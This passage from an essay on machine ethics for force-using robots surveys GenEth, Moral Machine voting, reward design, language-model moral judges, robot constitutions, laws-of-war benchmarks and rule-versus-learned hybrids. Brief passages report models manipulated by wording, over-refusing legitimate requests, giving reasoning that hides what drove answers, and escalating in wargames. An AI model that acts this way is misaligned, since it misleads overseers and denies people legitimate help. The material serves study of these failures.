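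Many patterns fit any set of examples, though. Suppose a program receives two cases from the depot gate: shooting a man who ran up with a grenade was right, and shooting a man who ran up with a telephone was wrong. "Shoot people who carry grenades" fits both verdicts. If the first man wore a green coat and the second a blue one, so does "shoot people in green coats". More cases would rule out some of the wrong patterns. People can also rule them out in advance by telling the program which features matter.

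### A principle from six driving cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that gets a great deal of help from ethicists. For each case, they list the features that matter, grade how far each option satisfies or violates the duty attached to each feature, and name the better option. The program then infers a principle that agrees with all their verdicts.

In the worked example, a car must either take control from its driver or leave him in charge. In case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the better option is to leave him in charge. In case 2, he weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the better option is to take control.

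| Case | Duty | Take control | Leave him in charge | Better option minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Stay in lane | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | Respect the driver's choices | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | Respect the driver's choices | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The program works from the last column:

1. It starts with a principle so general that it prefers every option to every other. The difference on each duty need only be at least −2, which is always true here.
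2. It reverses case 1 to get a verdict that the principle must reject. The differences become 0, 0 and −2.
3. It raises the minimums until the principle rejects the reversed case. A minimum of −1 on respect for the driver is enough.
4. That minimum also rejects the correct verdict in case 2, so the program adds a second clause for options that do better on staying in lane. It also tightens the first clause to reject the reverse of case 2.

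An option is now preferable if its difference is at least 1 on lane, or at least −1 on both lane and respect. In these cases, that means leaving the driver in charge unless taking over would keep the car in its lane.

Four more cases add speeding and imminent harm to people, and the final principle has five clauses. It lets a driver speed to hospital with a passenger, for example. But it doesn't settle whether the car should take over and swerve when a driver who is keeping to his lane is about to hit a pedestrian. Swerving is preferable under the clause on preventing harm, while leaving the driver in control is preferable under the clause on staying in lane. Each option is therefore preferable to the other, so the principle doesn't rank saving the pedestrian above staying in lane.

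A much simpler pattern avoids this. If lane and harm count double and the other duties count once, adding up the weighted differences reproduces all six verdicts and makes the car swerve. Anderson and Anderson rejected such weights because they had proved in earlier work that weights cannot capture every relationship between duties. Even so, the two patterns give the same verdict in every training case but different verdicts in the pedestrian case. The ethicists could correct the principle by adding that case to the training set, but only if someone thinks of it.

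The method has advantages for a robot that uses force. Investigators could trace a decision to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. The program also detects contradictions. If ethicists approve of shooting one armed man at the gate but condemn shooting another whose case has the same features and grades, the program prompts the ethicists to identify a difference, and they might add that the second man had raised his hands.

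To test the program, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Excluding that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Because about 60% of the questions were also training cases, much of this agreement shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used in training, not that the principle extends to new cases.

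Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how certain a soldier must be before he fires, so by this standard the method would leave many decisions about force to people.

### Votes on whom a car should spare

A program can learn moral judgement from the public instead of from ethicists. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues ran an online game about driverless cars, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each dilemma, somebody will die whatever the car does, and the player chooses who. The game gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though MIT News reported that only 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses.

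According to Vice, players generally chose to save people over animals, the young over the old and more lives over fewer. Most also spared law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. Preferences differed between three large clusters of countries, and the differences correlated with institutions and culture.

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, proposed turning its players' votes into a decision rule for driverless cars. From each player's choices, a program estimates how much that player cares about features such as age and the number of lives. It combines these estimates into a model of all the voters, and in a new dilemma the car does what the model predicts they would choose.

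Majority opinion is good evidence in some conditions, but it can be wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and a widely shared prejudice can easily have this effect. In the US Army's survey in Iraq, for example, fewer than half the troops agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, so a robot that took its standards from a vote among them would have learned that noncombatants do not deserve either.

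Votes can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose a third of voters rank the options at the gate as warn, close the gate, shoot; a third as close, shoot, warn; and a third as shoot, warn, close. Two-thirds then prefer warning to closing, two-thirds prefer closing to shooting, and two-thirds prefer shooting to warning. Someone has to choose a method for breaking the cycle, and different methods can favour different options.

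The Moral Machine's questions are also a poor guide to when force is justified. The players know exactly who will die, and nobody in the dilemmas is attacking anyone. The jaywalker comes closest to being responsible for the danger, but crossing against the lights doesn't make a person liable to be killed. The players' preference for sparing the young conflicts with the law, since proportionality doesn't treat an old civilian's death as a smaller loss than a young one's.

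### Writing a reward for "justified"

A program can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and changes its settings to earn more. This works well when a computer can count what matters. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simulated city that records every collision, hazard and traffic violation. A model trained with rewards based on these records had 8.9 times fewer collisions per 100 metres than one that relied on written instructions, and 3.4 times fewer than one trained to copy examples.

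In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly penalised a model for pointing at objects that its instructions told it not to handle. People had drawn boxes round these objects, so the computer only had to check whether the point fell inside a box.

An unjustified shot has no such box around it. Suppose an engineer gives the gate robot 10 points for shooting an attacker, takes away 100 for shooting anyone else, and gives nothing for holding fire. These points set a threshold, as the penalties for the two mistakes do in decision theory. Firing has a higher expected score than holding fire when the probability that the man is attacking exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91.

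Training can improve the robot's estimate of that probability, but the engineer fixed the moral standard when she chose 10 and 100. The robot also receives no penalty for shooting a man when closing a gate would have stopped him. To penalise that, the simulator would have to rerun the scene with the gate closed, using a model of human behaviour that may be wrong.

The reward also depends on luck. A robot that fires on a hunch and happens to hit an attacker gains 10 points. A robot that fires on overwhelming evidence at a man with a convincing toy grenade loses 100, although most people would blame it less than the first robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeActBench, a test outside robotics that separates whether the evidence at the time justified an action from whether the outcome was correct. A reward based on the evidence would be fairer, but someone would have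 to judge the evidence in every trial.

Engineers reduce that work by having people compare some of the outcomes and training a second model to predict their preferences. The second model then supplies the reward. Developers of language models use this method widely. But the second model only predicts what the raters would approve of, so a robot gets the same reward for a shot that merely looks justified on the recording as for one that is justified.

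### Language models as moral judges

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on text and can produce and evaluate language. It does not need a list of morally relevant features, because a user can describe a case in ordinary words and ask for a verdict.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an early model built to learn moral judgement from examples. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and people agreed with up to 92% of its answers in their tests. After its public release, users found that it would approve of genocide if they added that this would make everybody happy. The words "everybody happy" probably accompanied harmless actions in most of the training examples, which may explain why adding them led Delphi to approve. The developers later acknowledged widespread social bias in its answers and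 warned against using it for moral advice.

Later general-purpose models give much better answers. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. OpenAI has since released far stronger models. But the participants were rating written advice, and a well-written argument for the wrong action might also impress them.

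Wording still strongly affects which requests models refuse. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models would help with research misconduct. Among requests about machine learning, models refused 77.3% of those that stated the wrongdoing most openly, but 26.9% of those that hid it best. Research misconduct is far from armed force, but few officers who order an unlawful attack would describe it as unlawful.

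Models also refuse things they shouldn't. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. So a model's ability to discuss an exception is weak evidence that it will act on it. This matters for force because justified force is an exception to the rule against hurting people.

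### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has tried to guide such models with generated rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives with every request. The rules come from examples:

1. The system takes a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, suggests a dangerous addition such as a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it.
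3. The model invents situations for the scene, writes good and bad instructions for a robot, and writes rules against the bad ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. The system merges the rules and leaves out those that repeat or conflict with others.
5. The model looks for a case that a rule handles badly, amends the rule, and repeats the process.

The accompanying ASIMOV benchmark draws on altered photographs, hospital reports of injuries, and dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. The model must classify each instruction as undesirable or not or, if there is a constitution, as breaking its rules or not. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. The benchmark contains almost three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels.

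Google DeepMind also ran an adversarial version, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey any constitution. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro included these:

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A two-line "Good Person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
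| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, mainly reflects resistance to sabotage. In normal use, the 128 rules improved on having no rules by only 4.1 points, and the two-line rule did slightly better. The comparison with having no rules is also uneven, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. The long constitution runs to about 298,000 characters, which slows the model down.

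In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg under the rule "I should avoid harming living things". At the depot gate, the same rule would forbid shooting a man about to throw a grenade. One automatic amendment to Asimov's First Law allowed for minimising harm, which might permit the shot. But a rule that counts only harm, like Winfield's consequence engine, ignores who is threatening whom. The benchmark's questions are mostly about accidents and everyday safety, so a high score is little evidence of good judgement about attackers.

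In September 2025 Jindal and colleagues published a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with limits on what the robot could handle. They tested the leading models of the time:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from text | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge what an action would do to the risk | 74% for the best models |
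| Respect the robot's physical limits when choosing objects | Broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Danger was harder to recognise in video than in text. Accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. Models also had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by up to 0.75 seconds on average, and the man running at the gate covers 3.75 metres in that time. The developers have since replaced all three models, so these 2025 results don't measure what newer models can do.

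*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement also claimed progress in bringing a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Stopping is a sensible default in a factory, but at the gate a robot that stops may let an attacker through. Google DeepMind's description of the reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury, which clearly includes guarding a gate with a gun.

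### Tests on the laws of war

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight language models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused over 98%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, 80% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

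The requests were all meant to be unlawful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who develop military models, complain instead in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that public models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers. They want closed military models that never refuse. A robot that defends people needs to tell lawful from unlawful orders, and neither a high refusal rate nor a rate of zero shows that it can.

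A refusal may not reveal what the model recognised, either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 unexplained refusals by GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. The same wording could result from judging that an attack would be criminal or merely from reacting to the word "bomb". Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons for them.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* argues that refusing openly illegal orders is not enough, because much of war falls between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. It examines the sequences of actions that models choose in a simulated conflict. In earlier wargames, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and directing an imaginary country is very different from guarding a gate.

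In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to decisions about particular attacks. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 engagements drawn from conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, had military lawyers annotate each case, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. In the legal tests, a tactically sound plan conflicts with a legal constraint, for example because human shields are present or a military target shares a site with a protected building.

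Li and colleagues scored how often a model's recommendations complied with the law and, separately, how often it named the rules that applied. Separate scores are useful because a model could recite the rule on proportionality and then recommend a disproportionate attack. Recommendations from small models suited to field hardware violated the law at rates approaching 70%. The best closed models, which their developers run on large remote computers, did much better. Having models write out their reasoning before answering also reduced violations. Performance fell sharply when the researchers withheld information about the engagement.

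These results are more relevant to justified force than a test about bananas. But the models received written descriptions of each engagement, so the test leaves out most of the errors a camera would introduce.

### Deciding while the scene changes

A model that reasons at length may judge better, but people keep moving while it does so. In their simulated city, Xu and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 as they steered a robot through crowds. They froze the world during the model's deliberation in one condition and let it run in the other. In the hardest setting, the results were:

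| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |

About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still deciding. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during deliberation rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

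The test involved navigation, not force, but its response times show how little a robot could deliberate at the gate. Anthropic's Fable averaged 5.8 seconds per response at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at higher effort. In 5.8 seconds, the running man covers 29 of his 40 metres, and it is too late to close the gate. He finishes the run in 8 seconds, well before the model would respond at higher effort.

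An engineer could use a smaller, faster model that runs on the robot itself and would keep working if the enemy jammed the robot's radio link. But the small models in *WARBENCH* broke the law most often. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini scored 20 points below GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. Extra reasoning helped the small models in those tests, but it uses up some of the time they save. A model can also be fitted onto a small computer by storing its internal numbers less precisely, using four bits for each, but Li and colleagues found that this severely reduced performance too.

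Robot models have problems besides speed and size. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that the model it built to run on robots has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike its training data. A robot can also behave dangerously while completing its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that robot-control models that completed more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) concludes that robots doing specialised physical work need knowledge of the particular field as well as general common sense about safety.

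That knowledge is hard to supply for armed robots. Hospitals report about half a million injuries a year to the American database behind Google DeepMind's benchmark, but well-documented shootings at checkpoints are far rarer, and people often dispute whether they were justified. A robot will therefore meet scenes unlike any it has learned from, and it may misjudge them with no sign of doubt. Training it to ask a person when it is uncertain would help if there were time. If a model took 5.8 seconds to decide that it needed help with the man at the gate, the guard would have 2.2 seconds to look at the man's hand and answer.

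## Where written rules and learned judgement differ, and how they are combined

An engineer can write down when force is justified or have a program learn it from examples. To compare the two methods, suppose the depot also has an unarmed guard robot that patrols the queue. It can call out, step between two people or hold someone by the arms. It comes round a corner and sees Adam punch Ben.

Adam's punch could look much the same in four different situations. Ben may be the victim of an assault, or Adam may be defending himself because Ben attacked him a moment earlier. Adam may also be a plain-clothes policeman arresting Ben, who is struggling, or the two may be friends fooling about. If Ben is a victim and a shout doesn't stop Adam, the robot should hold Adam. If Ben is the attacker, it should hold Ben. It shouldn't intervene if they are friends, or if Adam is a policeman using no more force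 than the arrest requires.

### Writing the rule

The engineer might start with "If one person strikes another, restrain the one who struck." This is right for an assault and wrong for the other three cases, so she adds exceptions. But each exception has limits of its own:

| Don't restrain Adam if | But restrain him after all if |
|---|---|
| He is defending himself or someone else | Ben has stopped attacking, or Adam's force far exceeds the threat |
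| He is making a lawful arrest | Ben has stopped resisting |
| Ben has agreed to the blow | Ben has changed his mind, or Adam means to injure him |

The right-hand column needs exceptions too. If Ben stopped punching only to reach for a knife, Adam may still defend himself. English courts generally reject consent as a defence to deliberate injury, but make an exception for boxing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

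There are also cases the engineer didn't think of. Suppose Ben is choking on a piece of bread and Adam is hitting him between the shoulder blades, which is standard first aid. Ben isn't attacking anyone or resisting arrest, and he can't agree to the blow because he can't speak, so the robot pulls Adam away and Ben may die. The engineer can add an exception for first aid, but she will also need one for a man beating out flames on someone's coat. Each exception makes the robot more likely to miss a real attack, because it may now mistake an attacker who hits someone from behind for a rescuer.

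The engineer could finish the list of exceptions with "unless the blow is justified". That covers every case, but a camera can't detect justification. Even among narrower wordings, "Adam is defending himself" covers more cases than "Ben struck Adam within the last five seconds" but is harder to detect. In practice, the engineer stops adding exceptions when she judges that another would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

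She must also decide what the robot does when it can't tell whether an exception applies. Here, it came round the corner too late to see who started the fight. If it restrains Adam unless it detects an exception, it will sometimes hold a man while his attacker goes on hitting him. If it waits until it has ruled out every exception, it will stand by during many assaults. Some writers, including Anderson and Anderson, would keep machines out of such contested decisions. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reply in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that deciding not to act also has a moral side, as it does here if Adam is beating Ben.

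### What a classifier would learn

The engineer could instead train a classifier on thousands of video clips of people hitting each other, each labelled "step in" or "leave alone" by paid raters. She would not have to write a rule or define self-defence. The classifier may learn to use good evidence, such as who is backing away or whether both men are smiling. If the clips include first-aid videos, it may also get the choking case right.

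A classifier can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose half the training clips show assaults, mostly filmed by security cameras at night, and half show play, mostly filmed on phones in daylight. If 90% of the assault clips and 10% of the play clips are dark, a classifier that responds only to brightness will label 90% of all the clips correctly. It will do equally well on test clips from the same sources. But the depot's workers queue in the morning, when it is light, so the classifier would label nearly every assault there as play.

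Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin showed in 2016 that people can miss such a fault. They deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the program. After the researchers revealed which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three still did.

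The raters' labels can also be biased. In 1976 the psychologist Birt Duncan showed white American students a video of an argument that ended in an ambiguous shove. When a black man shoved a white man, 75% of the students called it violent, but when a white man shoved a black man, 17% did. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat skin colour as evidence of assault, and it would score well because it agreed with the raters. If an engineer wrote the same bias into a rule, a colleague could find it by reading the rule.

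### Comparing the two approaches

A learned system probably handles new cases better than a rule-based one. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* notes that the designer of a rule-based system must decide in advance which rules to include, so the system struggles with situations she didn't anticipate. A classifier trained on a wide range of scenes has a fair chance of recognising first aid even if nobody anticipated it, but it can misjudge an unfamiliar scene without indicating any uncertainty.

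Rules are more predictable than learned judgement, at least once the robot has described the scene. A model checker can go through every combination of a rule's conditions, but nobody can check every possible video. Small changes to an input can also reverse a learned verdict, as Delphi's users found. However, if camera software decides whether the condition "Adam is defending himself" is true, an outsider watching the fight can predict the robot's actions no better than he can predict the software's decision.

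Rules also make a decision easier to explain, because a robot can name the rule it applied. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* observes that people may put up with a satnav that chooses strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. Presumably they would feel at least as strongly about a robot that seized them without explanation. Naming a rule doesn't always reveal the moral outlook behind it, though. When Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 49 papers on ethical machines, two philosophers and a computer scientist could not agree, even after several rounds, on which type of ethical theory four of the papers used.

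A language model can give a fluent explanation of its answer that leaves out what determined it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and identified cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases. Newer models have replaced it, but an investigator would still need independent evidence that a robot's stated reason determined its action.

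If a rule-based robot mistakes first aid for unjustified force, its engineer can add an exception, check that the rest of the rule still works, and be sure that the robot will apply the exception whenever it detects first aid. If a classifier makes the same mistake, its engineer adds first-aid clips to the training data and retrains it. This will probably help, and it may also improve the classifier's judgements of similar scenes that would each have needed a separate exception. But retraining can change judgements that were correct before, so the engineer has to repeat all the tests.

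People can manipulate both written rules and learned judgement. Someone who knows that a robot restrains whoever throws a punch can taunt a man until he hits them, and the robot will then restrain him. Learned systems are vulnerable to tricks that no human guard would fall for. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Engineers can see how someone exploited a rule, but they may not see a classifier's weakness until someone discovers an input that triggers it.

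A system's speed depends more on its size than on whether it uses written rules or learned judgement. A computer can test a few dozen written conditions in well under a millisecond, but Bringsjord's theorem prover was slow. A small classifier can label an image in a fraction of a second, while the large language models in Xu and colleagues' simulated city needed several seconds or more per response, long enough for Adam to land many punches.

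### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Some philosophers think that the engineer could never finish her list, however long she worked on it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this claim in an argument against autonomous weapons, which the legal scholar John Danaher set out on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
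2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better sensors and faster computers could never remove. To support the second premise, they cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". The choking man illustrates McDowell's view that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will sooner or later give an answer that seems wrong.

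Jonathan Dancy, the leading moral particularist, gave a deeper reason for doubting rules. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that a fact that is a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against. He calls this holism about reasons. For example, the fact that Ben is lying still on the ground is a reason to pull Adam off him if Adam is kicking him, but a reason to leave Adam alone if he is pressing on Ben's chest to restart his heart.

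This doesn't yet show that rules must fail. The engineer can write one rule about kicking and another about resuscitation, so that Ben's stillness counts in opposite directions in the two cases. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued similarly that holism is compatible with moral principles. To rule out a complete code, a particularist also has to claim that the relevant contexts never run out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes such a view, in which a principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. If that is right, the engineer's list will always have gaps, though it could still cover nearly everything that happens in a queue outside a depot.

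The encyclopedia also distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from principles that guide people in deciding what to do. A robot could manage without the explanations, but it needs guidance. As the encyclopedia points out, a principle can be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgement. "Use no more force than necessary" helps a trained policewoman because she can already tell roughly how much force a struggling man requires, so it doesn't help a robot that lacks this ability. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for rule-based robots, and it arises even if particularists are wrong about the nature of morality.

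Danaher disputes the other premise. He argues that a robot's step-by-step instructions can be instructions for learning from cases, so nobody has to state the moral principles. He adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. His point about learning has become stronger since 2015, because many people now rate the moral advice from language models highly.

He is also supported by an assumption most philosophers accept, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So in principle there is a table that gives a verdict for every complete description of a situation. The table would be far too long to write, and particularists and their opponents agree that it wouldn't count as a set of moral principles, since it would explain nothing and be full of irrelevant detail. But a learned system can do without an explanation if it matches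 the table's verdicts closely enough in the situations it meets. The drawback is that nobody can find the system's errors by reading through it.

Purves and colleagues doubt that any computer could have what moral judgement requires, whether that is consciousness, practical wisdom or something else. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. They admit they may be mistaken, but hold that their view, if correct, applies to every future machine. Danaher considers these claims too uncertain to persuade everyone to reject autonomous weapons. He also describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to see why the people under attack should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues concede some of this, but answer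 that combatants must also act for the right reasons, which is a separate objection.

### The reply from law

States have already codified much of the ethics of force, even if nobody can codify the whole of morality. The laws of war and the rules for police set out what armed people may do, and armies teach these rules to recruits who have never read any philosophy. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, even defends letting autonomous machines formulate the law as well as administer and enforce it.

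Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks this underestimates how much people do when they follow a law. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he contrasts two extremes. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" leaves nothing to interpret, but an operating system may need around 100 million lines of such instructions. "Treat people with respect" is a single line that applies almost everywhere, but people have to work out what it requires each time. Most laws fall between the two.

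Schieman identifies three difficulties for a machine. Some laws command, some forbid and some permit. The meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require reasoning about a situation as a whole. The guard robot would face all three difficulties. It is allowed to hold people but has a duty to protect them, "attack" may or may not include a shove, and whether this shove is an attack could depend on something Ben shouted a minute ago. Schieman says people handle these problems so easily that they fail to notice them, but doesn't claim that engineers can't overcome them.

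The law helps engineers most where it is concrete. The rule "Do not attack a person who has surrendered" is fairly close to something a program could apply. Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" indicate what people should consider but leave the judgement to them. An engineer who turns those words into numbers is making a decision that the lawmakers left open.

### David Omand changes his mind

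Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones. According to CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014), the commission believed nobody would be able to program lethal autonomous weapons to comply with humanitarian law on distinction, proportionality and precaution for the foreseeable future.

By June 2026 he had changed his mind, as he told an audience at the Cheltenham Science Festival. In the essay based on his talk, Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he credits generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code, and argues that it should now be possible to train an AI to act ethically. No new ethics is needed, in his view, because the laws of war already supply the concepts. He lists the questions that a person deciding on an attack must answer today:

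- Is this a legitimate military target?
- How reliable is the intelligence behind that identification?
- What military effect would an attack have?
- How many civilians would it probably harm?
- Is that harm proportionate to the military advantage?
- Would some other means harm fewer civilians?
- Is there time to wait?

Omand regards these as "weighted trade-offs between competing values". Commanders would set the weights in advance, and the machine would look for the action that scores best under them. It would also log the weights so investigators could examine them later, which they can't do with a soldier's three-second decision under fire. If the machine chose wrongly, the commander who set the weights would be accountable. Omand doesn't claim that machines can be moral agents in any robust philosophical sense. He also thinks the sea poses easier ethical problems than a crowded city.

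Omand is right that explicit weights would expose some choices that soldiers now make without recording them. But weights would settle only some of the questions on his list, chiefly the one about proportionality and perhaps the one about how long to wait. Most of the others are about facts or predictions, and a wrong answer to one of them makes the weighing worthless. His essay cites no test in which a machine answered them well. The log might record a certainty of 0.93 that a man was a combatant, but investigators would still not know why the software produced that number.

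Weights are also a poor way to express absolute prohibitions. If a system subtracts 1,000 points for killing a man who has surrendered, a target worth 1,001 points outweighs the penalty, but the law forbids the killing whatever the target is worth. A designer who wanted to respect the law would have to add written rules to the system that Omand describes, to exclude prohibited attacks before the weighing began.

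Omand considers the matter urgent because, he says, Russia and China have already fielded weapons that make lethal decisions with no human in the loop. That claim seems at least disputable, since Autonomous Weapons Watch found that no weapon in routine use carried out every step by itself, but the argument about weights doesn't depend on it.

### A learned planner behind a written filter

Many designs now combine rules with learning. In the simplest kind of hybrid system, a learned planner proposes actions and a written filter removes the forbidden ones:

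1. Camera software describes the scene, for example "Adam struck Ben; Adam is not defending himself".
2. The planner ranks the possible actions. It might put "hold Adam" above "shout" and "do nothing".
3. The filter checks each action against its constraints, such as "never hold a person who is defending himself".
4. The robot carries out the highest-ranked action that passes. If none passes, it does something that people chose in advance, such as calling a human guard.

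Arkin's governor works roughly this way, although its designers wrote the planner as well as the rules. A serious weakness of learned planners is that they sometimes propose bizarre actions. The filter stops the robot from carrying out any that a written constraint forbids. Engineers can also verify the filter, as Dennis and Fisher did with ETHAN.

The filter's inputs have the same weakness. "Defending himself" is a phrase in a written rule, but a learned classifier determines whether it applies to Adam. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of self-defence scenes, and in those scenes the planner proposes holding the defender. If the filter uses the same classifier, it misses the same scenes and lets all these mistakes through. A separate classifier that also missed 10%, but made its mistakes independently, would let through only a tenth of them, or 1% of self-defence scenes. In practice, the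 two classifiers would probably share some mistakes, since neither has information about what happened before the robot came round the corner.

Early experiments largely avoided this problem. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies for the systems they surveyed either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or had something else supply the information in the right form. They propose a central arbiter that applies the rules, with a separate component to gather evidence on each ethically relevant feature. For the guard robot, one component might look for injuries and another for signs of a lawful arrest. Engineers could then test and replace each component separately, but they would still have to build one that recognises a lawful arrest.

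People can also supply the inputs by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes HERA, a system that represents actions and their consequences as a diagram of causes and effects and tests them against several ethical theories written in logic. A person has to build the diagram beforehand, and the system can't revise it when circumstances change. The inputs may therefore be accurate for a scene someone has studied in advance, but not for a fight that has just broken out.

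### A supervisor that applies norms to a learner

Another kind of hybrid system puts the rules to work on a program that learns by trial and error. In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" that checked such a program's actions against a set of written norms while it played a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which it was not supposed to eat the ghosts. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, then used the supervisor during training:

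1. The supervisor translates the current situation and the norms that apply to it into statements in defeasible deontic logic, a version of deontic logic in which a general rule gives way to an exception.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms require or forbid.
3. If the learner's action violates a norm, the learner receives a punishment.
4. The learner gradually changes its behaviour to avoid punishments while still doing its job.

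The logic suits the guard robot's rule. "Restrain the one who struck" holds by default, "unless he is defending himself" overrides it, and "unless the attack has ended" overrides that. The prover derives from the norms whether a punishment is due, so the engineer doesn't have to decide this for every situation.

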